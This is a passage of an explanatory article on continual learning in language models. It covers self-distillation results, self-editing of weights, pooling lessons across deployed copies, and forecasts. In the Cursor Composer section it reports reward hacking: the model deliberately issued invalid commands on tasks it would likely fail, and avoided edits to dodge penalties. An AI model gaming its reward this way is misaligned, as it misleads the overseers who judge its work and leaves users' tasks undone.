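The training took about four times as long as fine-tuning. The student also picked up odd habits from the teacher, such as beginning "Based on the text..." when it had no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training removed these habits. It was difficult to make deeper changes to how the model works, such as getting a model that answers immediately to reason first.

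### The case against relying on it

Other researchers soon got much worse results. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. They compared SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, with GRPO, a standard RL method that scores several attempts at the same problem against one another.

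SDPO learned faster than RL. In the first stage, it raised the model's score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, while RL raised it to 44.7%. But after all four stages, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. In a version whose teacher changed more quickly, scores collapsed during the third stage and stayed near zero. The RL model finished above its starting level in every category.

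Wang and colleagues argue that self-distillation changes a model more than the task requires. A mathematics problem may have many correct solutions. RL with a single score at the end rewards any of them, and the smallest change that makes correct solutions more likely leaves the model's style alone. In self-distillation, the teacher has one solution in its context and gives higher probability to wording that fits it. This pushes the student towards particular phrases and steps at every token, even where its own would have worked. SDPO also moved the weights further than RL did, which is consistent with this argument.

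The damage was greatest for tasks moderately similar to the new one. After training on mathematics, for instance, the model got worse at hard science questions and logic puzzles. This is worrying for learning on the job, because much of an employee's work consists of tasks that are similar but not identical.

Two remedies reduced the harm. Updating the teacher only every ten steps raised one version's average from 65.3% to 71.8%. The team also tried moving the weights halfway back to where they had been before the mathematics training, keeping only the strongest directions of change. This restored the logic score from 74.5% to 79.4% but lost about 6 of the 24 points gained in competition mathematics. The team tested both remedies after training in a single subject, so it isn't clear whether they would prevent the collapse over four subjects.

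*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a wider review, covers research up to August 2026. It concentrates on mathematics and on collapse, the field's term for a model gradually losing some of its ways of solving a problem. In one study of an 8-billion-weight model, self-distillation raised the chance of solving a problem at the first attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, and an average score would have shown only this improvement. But the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

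In tests on five models trained to reason at length, showing the teacher a full solution cut accuracy by as much as 17% of its previous value. The cause seems to be that a teacher that has the answer doesn't need to reconsider, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which models use when they are about to do so. The student learns to avoid these words, even though it still has to find the answer by itself.

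This seems at odds with Shenfeld's result, in which self-distillation raised a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. One finding from Robert and Qader may help explain the difference. Full demonstrations worked best when the model could write only short answers, and became harmful when it could reason at greater length.

The teacher's extra information therefore matters a lot. Giving it only the final answer helps little. Hints, plans and corrections that change only the faulty steps work better because they convey a skill. Robert and Qader propose the rule that extra information is safe when the student could infer it from what it will have at test time.

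That rule fits one-off problems better than it fits a job. The student can't work out from a patient's e-mail that the practice is closed on Wednesdays, but it can learn this because it's true for every e-mail. However, the teacher's context from a week of work also contains facts about single events, such as how Tuesday's dispute with a supplier ended. Distilling those could teach the student to sound sure about disputes it knows nothing about.

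Researchers still disagree about how to rank the methods by how much they make a model forget. Robert and Qader suggest that plain fine-tuning causes the most forgetting, self-distillation less, and RL with one score per attempt the least. That would reconcile Shenfeld's finding that self-distillation causes less forgetting than fine-tuning with Wang's finding that it causes more than RL. But the inventors of SDPO found that it harmed earlier abilities less than RL did. They tested it on one new task instead of a sequence, and nobody has settled whether that explains the difference.

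Robert and Qader answer "No, not naively" to the question of whether companies should use the method in production. They have good reasons to distrust small score changes in either direction. A common mathematics competition test has only thirty questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points, and the scores of the popular Qwen models can rise even when the training signal is random. Nearly all the studies they cite used models with no more than a few billion weights.

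### Models that write their own lessons

In Shenfeld's experiment GPT-5 turned the articles into exercises. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model does this for itself. The model reads a passage and writes training material based on it, and the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on that material. The copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. RL rewards the model for writing material that leads to good scores, so it gradually gets better at writing it.

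After this training, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages themselves. The material it wrote also worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, presumably because SEAL rewards whatever helps this particular model learn. The gain suggests that much of the weakness of transcript training comes from the form of the text.

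SEAL doesn't solve forgetting, since performance on earlier passages declined as the model went on to new ones. It also lets the model change less than its name implies. The follow-up *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any procedure by which a system changes itself, and notes that SEAL lets the model choose only the training data and a few settings, while the rule for updating the weights stays fixed. SEAL's reward also depends on questions with known answers, which a dental practice doesn't have.

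### Changing fewer weights, or changing them at different speeds

Another approach keeps ordinary training but limits which weights it can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a layer that works like a huge table of slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model a new fact, they updated only the slots it used heavily for that fact and seldom for other text. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on an older test of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts.

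That is a very large improvement for facts, but it may not carry over to skills. A judgement such as how urgent a complaint sounds affects nearly every call, so it would have no rarely used slots of its own.

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for one input and usually discards the change afterwards, so it addresses a different problem from lasting learning. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used it to replace most of the working memory that grows as a model reads. Their model trains itself to predict a long document as it reads, which stores what it has read in its weights. With 3 billion weights, it used longer contexts as well as a standard model that keeps every token in its cache, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

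This looks like the transcript training that fails elsewhere. It works here because, during the original training, the developers chose starting weights from which a few such updates would be useful. So a method that fails on a finished model might succeed on one built to learn that way, which is similar to Javed's reason for wanting to start again. But the model resets for each new document, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could keep a lesson for months.

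Self-distillation can also run at test time. Robert and Qader report that SDPO, given repeated feedback on one hard problem, needed a third as many attempts to have the same chance of solving it as a model that simply kept trying.

Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a set of learning processes inside one another. Its prototype, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, with block $i$ changing its weights once every $C_i$ steps. A block with a small $C_i$ can pick up something from the current page and lose it soon afterwards, while one with a large $C_i$ keeps what recurs over a long stretch. This resembles McClelland and colleagues' account of the hippocampus and neocortex, but with more than two speeds.

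Hope predicted text and handled long contexts better than standard models of similar size. The researchers built it as a proof of concept, far smaller than commercial models. In October 2026, Behrouz and Mirrokni presented a "wake" and "sleep" method that extends the idea.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion weights edit those weights itself instead of training it. In a programming session, the model could read and overwrite its weights, see its marked answers to practice mathematics problems, and run itself up to 20 times to compare an edited version with the original. The software blocked the calculations that ordinary training uses to decide how each weight should change, so the model had to choose its edits by reasoning.

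In one session the model found that 96% of the answers it finished were right but that about 80% ran out of space first. It then found a direction in which its internal activity differed between the two kinds of answer. Its first edits made things worse, so it dropped them. When it weakened that direction by 5% in an early layer, its accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

A later session produced the main result, a gain of 6.6 points on 490 problems the model had not seen. The model achieved this by raising one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. After the edit, fewer of its answers hit the length limit. On one problem, the original version had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

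Smaller models in the same family did badly with the same tools. One with 2 billion weights made no edit. One with 4 billion added random noise, scored zero on its own tests and withdrew its changes. One with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights.

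The result is more relevant to models' ability to diagnose themselves than to learning on the job. The model found a setting that stopped it from rambling, but it didn't learn any mathematics or facts. Every session began from the original weights, so the improvements didn't build on one another. In eight sessions the model submitted three edits, each replacing the one before, and withdrew the rest.

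The team also overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with noise, then had the model repair the copy. The repair raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The team likens this to a physician treating himself, but the undamaged model did the reasoning.

### Rehearsing in a simulated world

None of these methods creates more experience, and Patel thinks a single job supplies too little. His most speculative proposal is "dreaming". After a session, the model would build a simulation of the situation it had just faced, try many strategies there, and reinforce the ones that worked. He imagines a user starting this compute-intensive rehearsal by typing a command, whereas today's command only writes a summary. If it worked, companies could use computing power to practice for a particular user, and Patel would count this as a fourth way to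 scale AI, after pretraining, RL and longer reasoning.

His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that after about two hours of play on each game, or about 100,000 moves, the program's median score across the games was slightly above that of human players. While it played, it learned a model of how the game responds to each move, and it used this model to look ahead before choosing. It tried out dozens of imagined moves for each real one, so it had millions to learn from. Whether it learned from less experience than a person therefore depends on whether imagined moves count as experience.

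Atari games are unusually easy to simulate. The player has at most 18 possible actions, everything important is on the screen, the same move in the same position nearly always has the same result, and the game keeps score. EfficientZero could learn both the rules and the strategy from the same two hours of play.

Suppose instead that a model is practising how to calm an angry patient. The simulated patient has to react as a real one would, but the model can base those reactions only on the few calls it has handled and what it learned in pretraining. If its simulated patients calm down whenever they get a discount, and real ones don't, the model will learn to offer discounts, and more rehearsal will only reinforce this. Practice in a simulation can't correct the simulation's mistakes, so the model would have to check its predictions against real calls. Those are scarce, and dreaming was meant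 to reduce the need for them.

Pretraining may still make dreaming practical for some kinds of work. A model that has read many customer complaints doesn't have to learn from scratch how people behave. It could also build close copies of software, as Patel expects for computer use, and rehearse a firm's own procedures in them. Dreaming looks weakest for what Patel says only deployment reveals, such as how one organisation really works, because a model can't simulate what it hasn't learned.

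### How far the tests are from a job

The table below sets out what researchers have tested. Percentages in the column on forgetting are scores unless the entry says otherwise.

| Method and test | Size of model (weights) | Successive tasks | Forgetting measured | Source of the experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, Shenfeld and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 | Little: after one skill, older tests went from 65.5% to between 64.5% and 65.4% | Expert answers to test questions |
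| Self-distillation (SDPO), Wang and colleagues | — | 4 | Severe: tool use went from 48.9% to 9.9% | Benchmark problems with feedback |
| SEAL | 7 billion | A series of passages | Earlier passages faded as new ones came | Short passages with known questions |
| Sparse memory updates, Lin and colleagues | About 1 billion | 1 set of new facts | Older test fell by 11% of its score | Trivia facts |
| Test-time training, Tandon and colleagues | 3 billion | None, since the model resets | Not relevant | Long documents |
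| Editing its own weights, Fan and colleagues | 27 billion | 1, restarted each time | Main test covered only the same kind of problem | Marked mathematics problems |
| Dreaming | No language model yet | None | None | Atari games, for EfficientZero |

Rung 4 is therefore possible on a small scale. Models of several billion weights have learned a few things in a row and kept most of their other abilities. But no test in the table resembles six months of work. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, the 200,000 tokens of articles in Shenfeld's experiment amount to about 75 hours of listening, or two working weeks. The researchers also knew when one task ended and the next began, and they had correct answers. An employee switches between tasks all day, hears about some mistakes weeks later, and has to unlearn old facts, for example when the practice reopens on Wednesdays.

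The biggest uncertainty is how small losses add up. Suppose a model distils its experience once a week for six months, or 26 times. In Shenfeld's results, scores on the older tests fell by about 0.15% of their value after the medical or tool training and by about 1.5% after chemistry. If every update lowered scores by the same fraction, the total loss would be about 4% in the first case and about a third in the second. Losses might level off as the model settles into a job, or they might accelerate, as they seem to have done for Wang and colleagues. A sequence of three or four tasks is too short to show which.

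## What happens when many copies pool what they learn

A model that learned only from its own job would be, at best, like an employee with a good memory. But a developer runs the same model in many workplaces at once, and it can copy and combine weights, which nobody can do with brains. Pooled learning means merging what these copies learn in different jobs into one model. If the copy at one dental practice learned to recognise a frightened caller, the copies at every other practice could have the same skill the next morning.

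### One model for every job

Patel argued in his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that copies of such an AI would spread through the economy, learn their jobs as people do, and combine what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might become a superintelligence quite quickly without any further progress in algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

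In Patel's version of an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve through ordinary work for customers, so the improvement depends on how many customers hand over their work and how fast. The term usually means that AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still, but Patel's version doesn't require this.

Patel has since described how the merging might happen. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he passes on a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents could do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb them in batches. The agents could be specialists that share a common core. In June 2026 Patel imagined an agent that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model would distil what the agent learned and get better at tasks close to those it could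 already do. Customers would then start to give it those tasks, and it would learn from them in the same way.

The user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down only determines whether the developer keeps the week's lessons. The lessons themselves would come from the session, through a method such as self-distillation. A satisfied user may also approve work that contains a mistake nobody has noticed yet.

When Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 whether he expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment, Sutskever talked about economic growth instead. He thought very rapid growth was possible, because firms would have strong reasons to employ an AI that learns quickly. He wouldn't say how rapid it would be. He said such an AI would be a very efficient worker, but "the world is just really big" and its parts move at different speeds. He added that regulation might hold deployment back, and that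 countries with more favorable rules would grow faster.

Sutskever also doubts that one model would end up with all the skills. He expects companies to specialise, because a firm that has used a huge amount of computing and experience to become superb at litigation will be hard to catch, and its rivals will prefer to master something else. Patel objected that whichever company built the learner first could put a copy in every occupation. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said, without giving a further reason, that his strong intuition was that things wouldn't go that way.

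### One lesson from 400 million requests a day

The product that comes closest to pooled learning is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits that programmers can accept with the Tab key or reject. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these choices.

Cursor wanted fewer bad suggestions, since each one is a distraction. In a simplified version of its reward, the model gets 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

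$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only above that threshold. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and what the programmer might do next.

The training method requires reactions to suggestions made by the current version of the model. After each update the old reactions are out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect more. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At more than 400 million requests a day, that is at least 25 to 33 million requests per round.

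The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. The model mainly learned from its users when not to make a suggestion.

Tab suits pooling unusually well because every user gives the same kind of feedback, by accepting or rejecting a suggestion. The feedback arrives within seconds, and nobody has to interpret it. When a programmer in Lagos rejects a suggestion, the model learns something that also helps a programmer in Oslo.

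Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes larger changes. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they train on live users because a company can simulate a programmer's computer well but can't simulate the programmer as well. Each five-hour training cycle draws on billions of tokens from real use.

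In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, and the company does not say how many users or cycles the comparison covered. The reward signal is also so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data.

The model also found ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, since real users complain when their work doesn't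 get done. Complaints are a good safeguard against faults that annoy users, but a much weaker one against faults they don't see. Anything bad that a pooled model learns also reaches every user with the next release.

### A separate model for every team

Other companies want each client to have a model that learns that client's business. Engram trains a model for each team, using the team's documents and its conversations with AI agents. Engram co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin say in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want a model that knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for years.

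Lin argues that the big laboratories can't supply this with a single model, because much of what a team would teach it is private, and two companies may want the same task done differently.

A team also produces very little data. If ten programmers together triggered 20,000 Tab requests a day, they would need more than three years to supply the 25 million that Cursor gets from all its users in one round. Their other work is even harder to learn from, because a single week can include a budget, a job interview and a quarrel with a supplier, each of which teaches something different. Charles O'Neill and Harry Partridge of Baseten describe the same contrast in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026). A model that summarises documents sees thousands of them and gets plenty of feedback, while an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on.

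Engram gets round the shortage partly by training only a small add-on to an existing model. This requires access to the model's weights, so open models are the easiest for the company to work with. Biderman says a model that has absorbed a team's knowledge can use 100 times fewer tokens, because it no longer has to search and reread the same files. This is the company's own claim, but it is plausible for questions about who does what in a firm, where the answer is spread over many documents. Using fewer tokens saves money but doesn't show that the answers are better, since looking facts up was at least as accurate in Shenfeld's experiment. Biderman also says that nobody has worked out which knowledge belongs in the weights and which a model should look up.

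Noeri, founded by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, announced $110 million in funding in November 2026. According to Noeri, its system studies a client's data and improves the instructions, the tools and the choice of model for each step. It changes weights only "where it pays off", and a person approves each change. This suggests that even a company founded to build self-improving AI expects much of the benefit to come from outside the weights. Choi says a small specialised system beat GPT-5 on one research group's tasks, according to Inc. Russia, which also reports that Noeri has published no independent comparisons, revenue figures or number of paying clients.

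Engram and Noeri teach models different things for different clients but don't merge the lessons. Cursor merges lessons from its users into one model for everyone, although it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Patel's forecast requires a company both to teach models different things and to merge what they learn.

### How a developer could merge the lessons

The simplest method is to send the records of every job to one place and retrain a single model on the mixture. Cursor does roughly this. The method avoids the worst forgetting because the model trains on old and new material together.

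Shared retraining works only if clients hand over their records and the developer can tell good work from bad in every occupation. It also has trouble with facts that differ between clients. If a third of dental practices close on Wednesdays and the records don't identify the practice, the model learns that a practice has a one-in-three chance of being closed on Wednesdays. That is right on average but doesn't help a receptionist, who needs the hours of one particular practice. The developer could add each practice's name to the records, but the model would then have to memorise thousands of timetables that it could look up in a file.

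A developer could instead let each copy train separately and average the weights afterwards. Then only the weights have to travel. If $\theta_0$ is the common starting point and $\Delta_i$ is the change that copy $i$ made to it, the merged model of $N$ copies is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

Averaging the weights of two copies can destroy what both have learned. For example, a network might have one input $x$ and two units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight. The network then adds the two results. If one unit has the weights 1 and 1 and the other has −1 and −1, the network returns $x$. It still returns $x$ if the two units swap weights. But averaging the weights of these two networks makes every weight 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for any input.

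Copies of one trained model that have changed only a little don't usually swap roles in this way, so averaging does them less harm, but it still weakens their lessons. If one copy in a thousand has learned something, averaging shrinks its change to the weights to a thousandth of its size. Lessons that most copies learned survive, while the rare ones, which no single copy could have collected alone, mostly vanish. The developer could add the changes up instead, which would keep each lesson at full size but subject to interference from all the others. If the changes are unrelated, that interference grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 copies would produce about 100 times as much as one.

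Engram's add-ons, called adapters, are easier to handle. In the most common type, the original table of weights $W$ stays fixed, and the software uses

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. For a $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of width 16 has only 131,072. That suits a client with little data, and the client can remove the adapter if it goes wrong.

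However, $W$ runs out of room if a developer adds many adapters together. A table of that size has 4,096 independent directions, and 256 unrelated adapters of width 16 can use them all, so any further adapter must overlap with the earlier ones. The developer can instead keep the adapters separate and load the right one for each request, but this doesn't pool what they have learned. When the model deals with an angry hotel guest, it doesn't use what another adapter has learned about calming angry patients.

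Millidge's hive mind would rely on distillation, in which the central model trains to match each specialist copy's predictions on tasks from that copy's job. The copies' weights don't have to be compatible, and the central model can store what it learns in its own way. But a lesson carries over only if the training includes a task that requires it, so lessons about rare events may be missed. Someone must also run every specialist to obtain its predictions, and must decide which predictions to use when two specialists disagree. The experiments with self-distillation taught a model three or four skills, while a hive mind would have to absorb thousands, repeatedly.

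O'Neill and Partridge give a general reason to expect problems. Suppose one part of a network uses the signal X for danger, and another part has learned to respond to X. If training changes the signal to Y, the second part still responds to X, and the two no longer work together. They wrote about parts of a single network, but the argument applies at least as well to copies that change separately, because a merged network combines early layers from one copy with later layers adapted to another. They conclude that the drawbacks of continual learning grow with how much a model knows, and they expect a future of many specialist models that call on one another without sharing weights.

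Baseten makes its money by running many models for clients, so it would benefit from this future. O'Neill and Partridge also give no measurements to support the claim that the cost grows faster than the model's range. In Shenfeld's results, larger models gained more from self-distillation than smaller ones, which suggests the opposite, though only over the small range of model sizes tested.

Patel's argument for pooling is also in tension with his claim that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. The more a job depends on such knowledge, the less a copy doing it can learn that would help copies at other companies. Copies could still share skill at joining a new workplace, such as working out whom to ask, which documents to distrust and what the boss really wants. A model that had started ten thousand jobs might be extremely good at starting the next one. Whether it would learn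 that general skill, or only ten thousand sets of local habits, depends on the same weakness in generalisation that Sutskever complains about.

### Three thousand lifetimes

Greenblatt's reply to Patel's first essay contains the best quantitative argument for an explosion. He puts the computation that a brain performs in a human lifetime at about $3\times10^{23}$ operations and expected developers to reach training runs of $10^{27}$ soon:

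$$\frac{10^{27}}{3\times10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

If a model learned as much as a person does from the same experience and the same amount of computation, one training run would equal about 3,300 human lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt thinks this would produce vastly superhuman AI almost at once. A model with a lifetime's experience in each of 3,300 occupations would be close to what Patel describes.

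There would be enough written experience to train on. At Patel's figure of 200 million tokens per childhood, 3,300 childhoods come to 660 billion tokens, a small part of what frontier models already train on. The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain, but the argument holds even if the estimate is far too low. If a lifetime takes 100 times more computation than Greenblatt supposes, the run still uses as much as 33 lifetimes.

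Greenblatt uses the figure mainly to show that, since developers have roughly enough computing power and still don't have such an AI, models must either learn less from each experience than people do or need far more computation to learn as much. In the second case, he says, learning on the job might not lead to superintelligence so quickly.

The methods that promise better sample efficiency, such as self-distillation and dreaming, use more computation. If a model needed 1,000 times as much computation as a brain to learn from an hour of experience, the same training run would cover 3.3 lifetimes of experience. The model would still improve through its work, but only as fast as its developer could buy chips, which are also needed to serve customers.

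Greenblatt's calculation also concerns one training run in one place. Copies that learn in separate workplaces would have to merge their lessons before any single mind had all that experience, so the argument assumes this is possible.

He expects developers to make up for poor sample efficiency in other ways, such as practice environments and far more data than a person gets. He also thinks AI systems will probably automate AI research before they match the best human learners. If so, the ordinary kind of intelligence explosion might start first, and learning on the job would be one of its results.

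### What the millionth copy learns

By December 2025 Patel had become more cautious. He compared continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which researchers have been improving ever since. He expected continual learning to progress just as gradually, with no single moment when somebody solves it.

He also expected each additional copy to contribute less. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their clients and the next thousand would learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guessed the gains would follow a power law in the number of copies.

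For example, suppose a job involves many kinds of problem, and the probability of meeting the $k$-th most common kind is proportional to $k^{-1/b}$, where $b$ is a number between 0 and 1. After all the copies together have handled $N$ problems, the $k$-th kind has come up about $C N k^{-1/b}$ times, where $C$ is a constant. The copies have probably met every kind for which this number is at least 1, which is every $k$ up to $(CN)^b$. The number of distinct lessons therefore grows as $N^b$.

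A large $b$ means the job has a long tail of rare problems. By the same reasoning, the share of the work made up of problems no copy has met shrinks as $N^{b-1}$. Nobody has measured $b$ for any occupation, so the two values in the table are only examples.

| Number of copies, compared with the start | Distinct lessons, b = 0.5 | Distinct lessons, b = 0.8 | Unfamiliar work left, b = 0.5 | Unfamiliar work left, b = 0.8 |
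|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 6.3 times | 32% | 63% |
| 100 times | 10 times | 40 times | 10% | 40% |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 1,600 times | 1% | 16% |

With 100 times more copies, the pool gains 10 times as many lessons in the job with the short tail and about 40 times as many in the job with the long tail. So copies learn more from pooling when the tail is long, but more of the work also stays unfamiliar. A reader who replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site agreed that consulting may have a short tail but thought AI research has a very long one, so that even the billionth copy would see something new. The same reader pointed out that automating 100% of AI research would be worth far more than automating 90 to 99% of it, which would make the last few percent both the slowest part to learn and the most valuable.

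Having many copies can make up for slow learning. Another reader argued that a group of AI agents might need 1,000 times more data than a person to master a skill and still master it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting the data. In the illustration, if a model must meet a kind of problem $m$ times before it learns the lesson, the number of lessons grows as $(N/m)^b$. With $m$ at 1,000, a pool of 50,000 copies learns as much as 50 copies that need to see each kind of problem only once, and 50 colleagues who instantly shared everything they learned would still be a formidable team.

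Pooling works only for problems that recur in many workplaces. The reader's own exception was winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Knowledge specific to one firm is another exception, because only that firm's copies encounter it. Extra copies also don't make results arrive sooner. A thousand AI lawyers can draft a thousand contracts in a day, but they still have to wait for the first disputes to learn which clauses failed.

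Sutskever adds a reason to expect diminishing returns even in research. Asked about having a million copies of himself, he said he wasn't sure more copies would add much, because "you want people who think differently". Copies that learned in different jobs would begin to differ, and by August 2026 Patel was predicting that AI minds would become more diverse for this reason. Merging them into one model would tend to undo those differences.

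Better models attract more work, which produces more lessons, which make the models better. In the illustration with $b = 0.5$, this loop would sustain itself only if customers responded to each doubling of the model's lessons by using four times as many copies. With $b = 0.8$, they would need to use about 2.4 times as many. That could happen early on, when AI does only a small part of the world's work, but it couldn't continue once most jobs already used a copy. On these assumptions, deployment alone would produce a surge that later levels off rather than an explosion, unless the lessons also made the model a better learner or helped researchers improve its algorithms.

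### Private weights, reluctant clients and lock-in

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel predicted how learning on the job would affect the business of AI. Some of his predictions bear directly on how much companies will manage to pool what copies of an AI learn.

Serving separate models can be expensive because a chip spends much of its time reading a model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when more than 2,400 requests share the same weights. A large company might generate enough traffic to fill such a batch with requests to its own version. A single user with private weights might pay more than 100 times as much for the same computing as someone sharing a full batch.

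Adapters avoid most of this penalty, because users can share the main weights and each add a small part of their own. Patel's estimate applies only if a client's knowledge needs a full set of changed weights. Frequent updates also make a model harder to speed up. According to Baseten, the usual techniques, such as reusing the stored working memory of an earlier request, rely on the weights staying the same, but continual learning can produce a new version every hour.

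A dental practice will therefore probably get a shared model with notes or a small adapter, while a bank could afford its own weights. This makes pooling harder, because the firms with the most valuable experience are also best able to keep it private.

Many clients will not want AI companies to train on their sessions. Patel expects the companies to offer discounts to clients who allow it, especially on difficult and valuable work, much as Google gives away search. They may also withhold their best models from clients who refuse. Some suppliers are working on a compromise. Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* presents a talk by Arjun Karanam of the company Trajectory on how to learn from interactions without training on customers' data. Patel admits that combining many clients' weights may be harder than updating one client's, but he is confident that researchers will solve the problem.

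Clients also have reason to hesitate because changing suppliers would become harder. At present a programmer can begin a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Once a model has spent months learning a firm's business, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Patel expects suppliers to charge high margins as a result. Noeri appeals to the worry about lock-in by promising that clients will own their models. A client that kept its own records could also use them to train the next supplier's model, which would make switching easier.

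Patel also expects companies to release their strongest models sooner. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a four-month delay like that would mean lost experience, and a competitor with a slightly worse model could use the time to catch up.

His view of who would benefit has changed. In December 2025 he expected no runaway advantage for the first company to make progress on continual learning, because rivals would soon copy it. He noted that earlier supposed advantages, such as data from chat users, had done very little to reduce competition. In August 2026 he predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate and that leading companies would gain a clear defence against competitors. Both predictions could be true if lock-in protected each company's existing clients while several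 companies stayed close to the front. But he doesn't explain why experience from deployment would succeed where chat data failed. Cursor has one of the largest streams of such experience, and a competitor could easily match the 2 to 3% improvements it measured in Composer.

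## How soon: the case for a few years and the case for ten or more

Copies of a model can't pool their lessons until they can retain them. Forecasts of when that will happen run from 2026 to 2045, but the forecasters rarely mean the same thing. Some mean a learner as capable as a person, on rung 4, while others would accept any system that improves from week to week. Several give a date only for superintelligence, or for AI that does AI research by itself, and expect learning on the job to arrive along the way.

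### The forecasts on record

The clearest disagreement dates from June 2025. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. He works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over their own development.

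Most of the later forecasts come from Patel's podcast. In September 2026 he interviewed Beren Millidge, Charlie O'Neill and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave their dates in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave his in an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

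| Forecaster and date | What the forecast covers | Date or probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning any white-collar job as a person does (rung 4) | 50% by 2032 | Open |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, August 2025 | Continual learning, rung not specified | "Not as difficult as it seems", no date | Too vague to score |
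| Karpathy, October 2025 | An AI that people would employ like an intern, which has to remember what they tell it | About ten years | Open |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years | Open |
| Patel, December 2025 | Early versions, then human-level learning on the job | 2026, then 5 to 10 more years | First part roughly right, second open |
| Douglas, by January 2026 | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way", rung not specified | 2026 | Wrong for rung 4, unless something appears in the last weeks |
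| Patel, June 2026 | Agents that work for a week and pass approved lessons to the shared weights | End of 2027, no probability | Open |
| Schulman, September 2026 | AI better than top experts at all work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years | Open |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year | Open |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Open |
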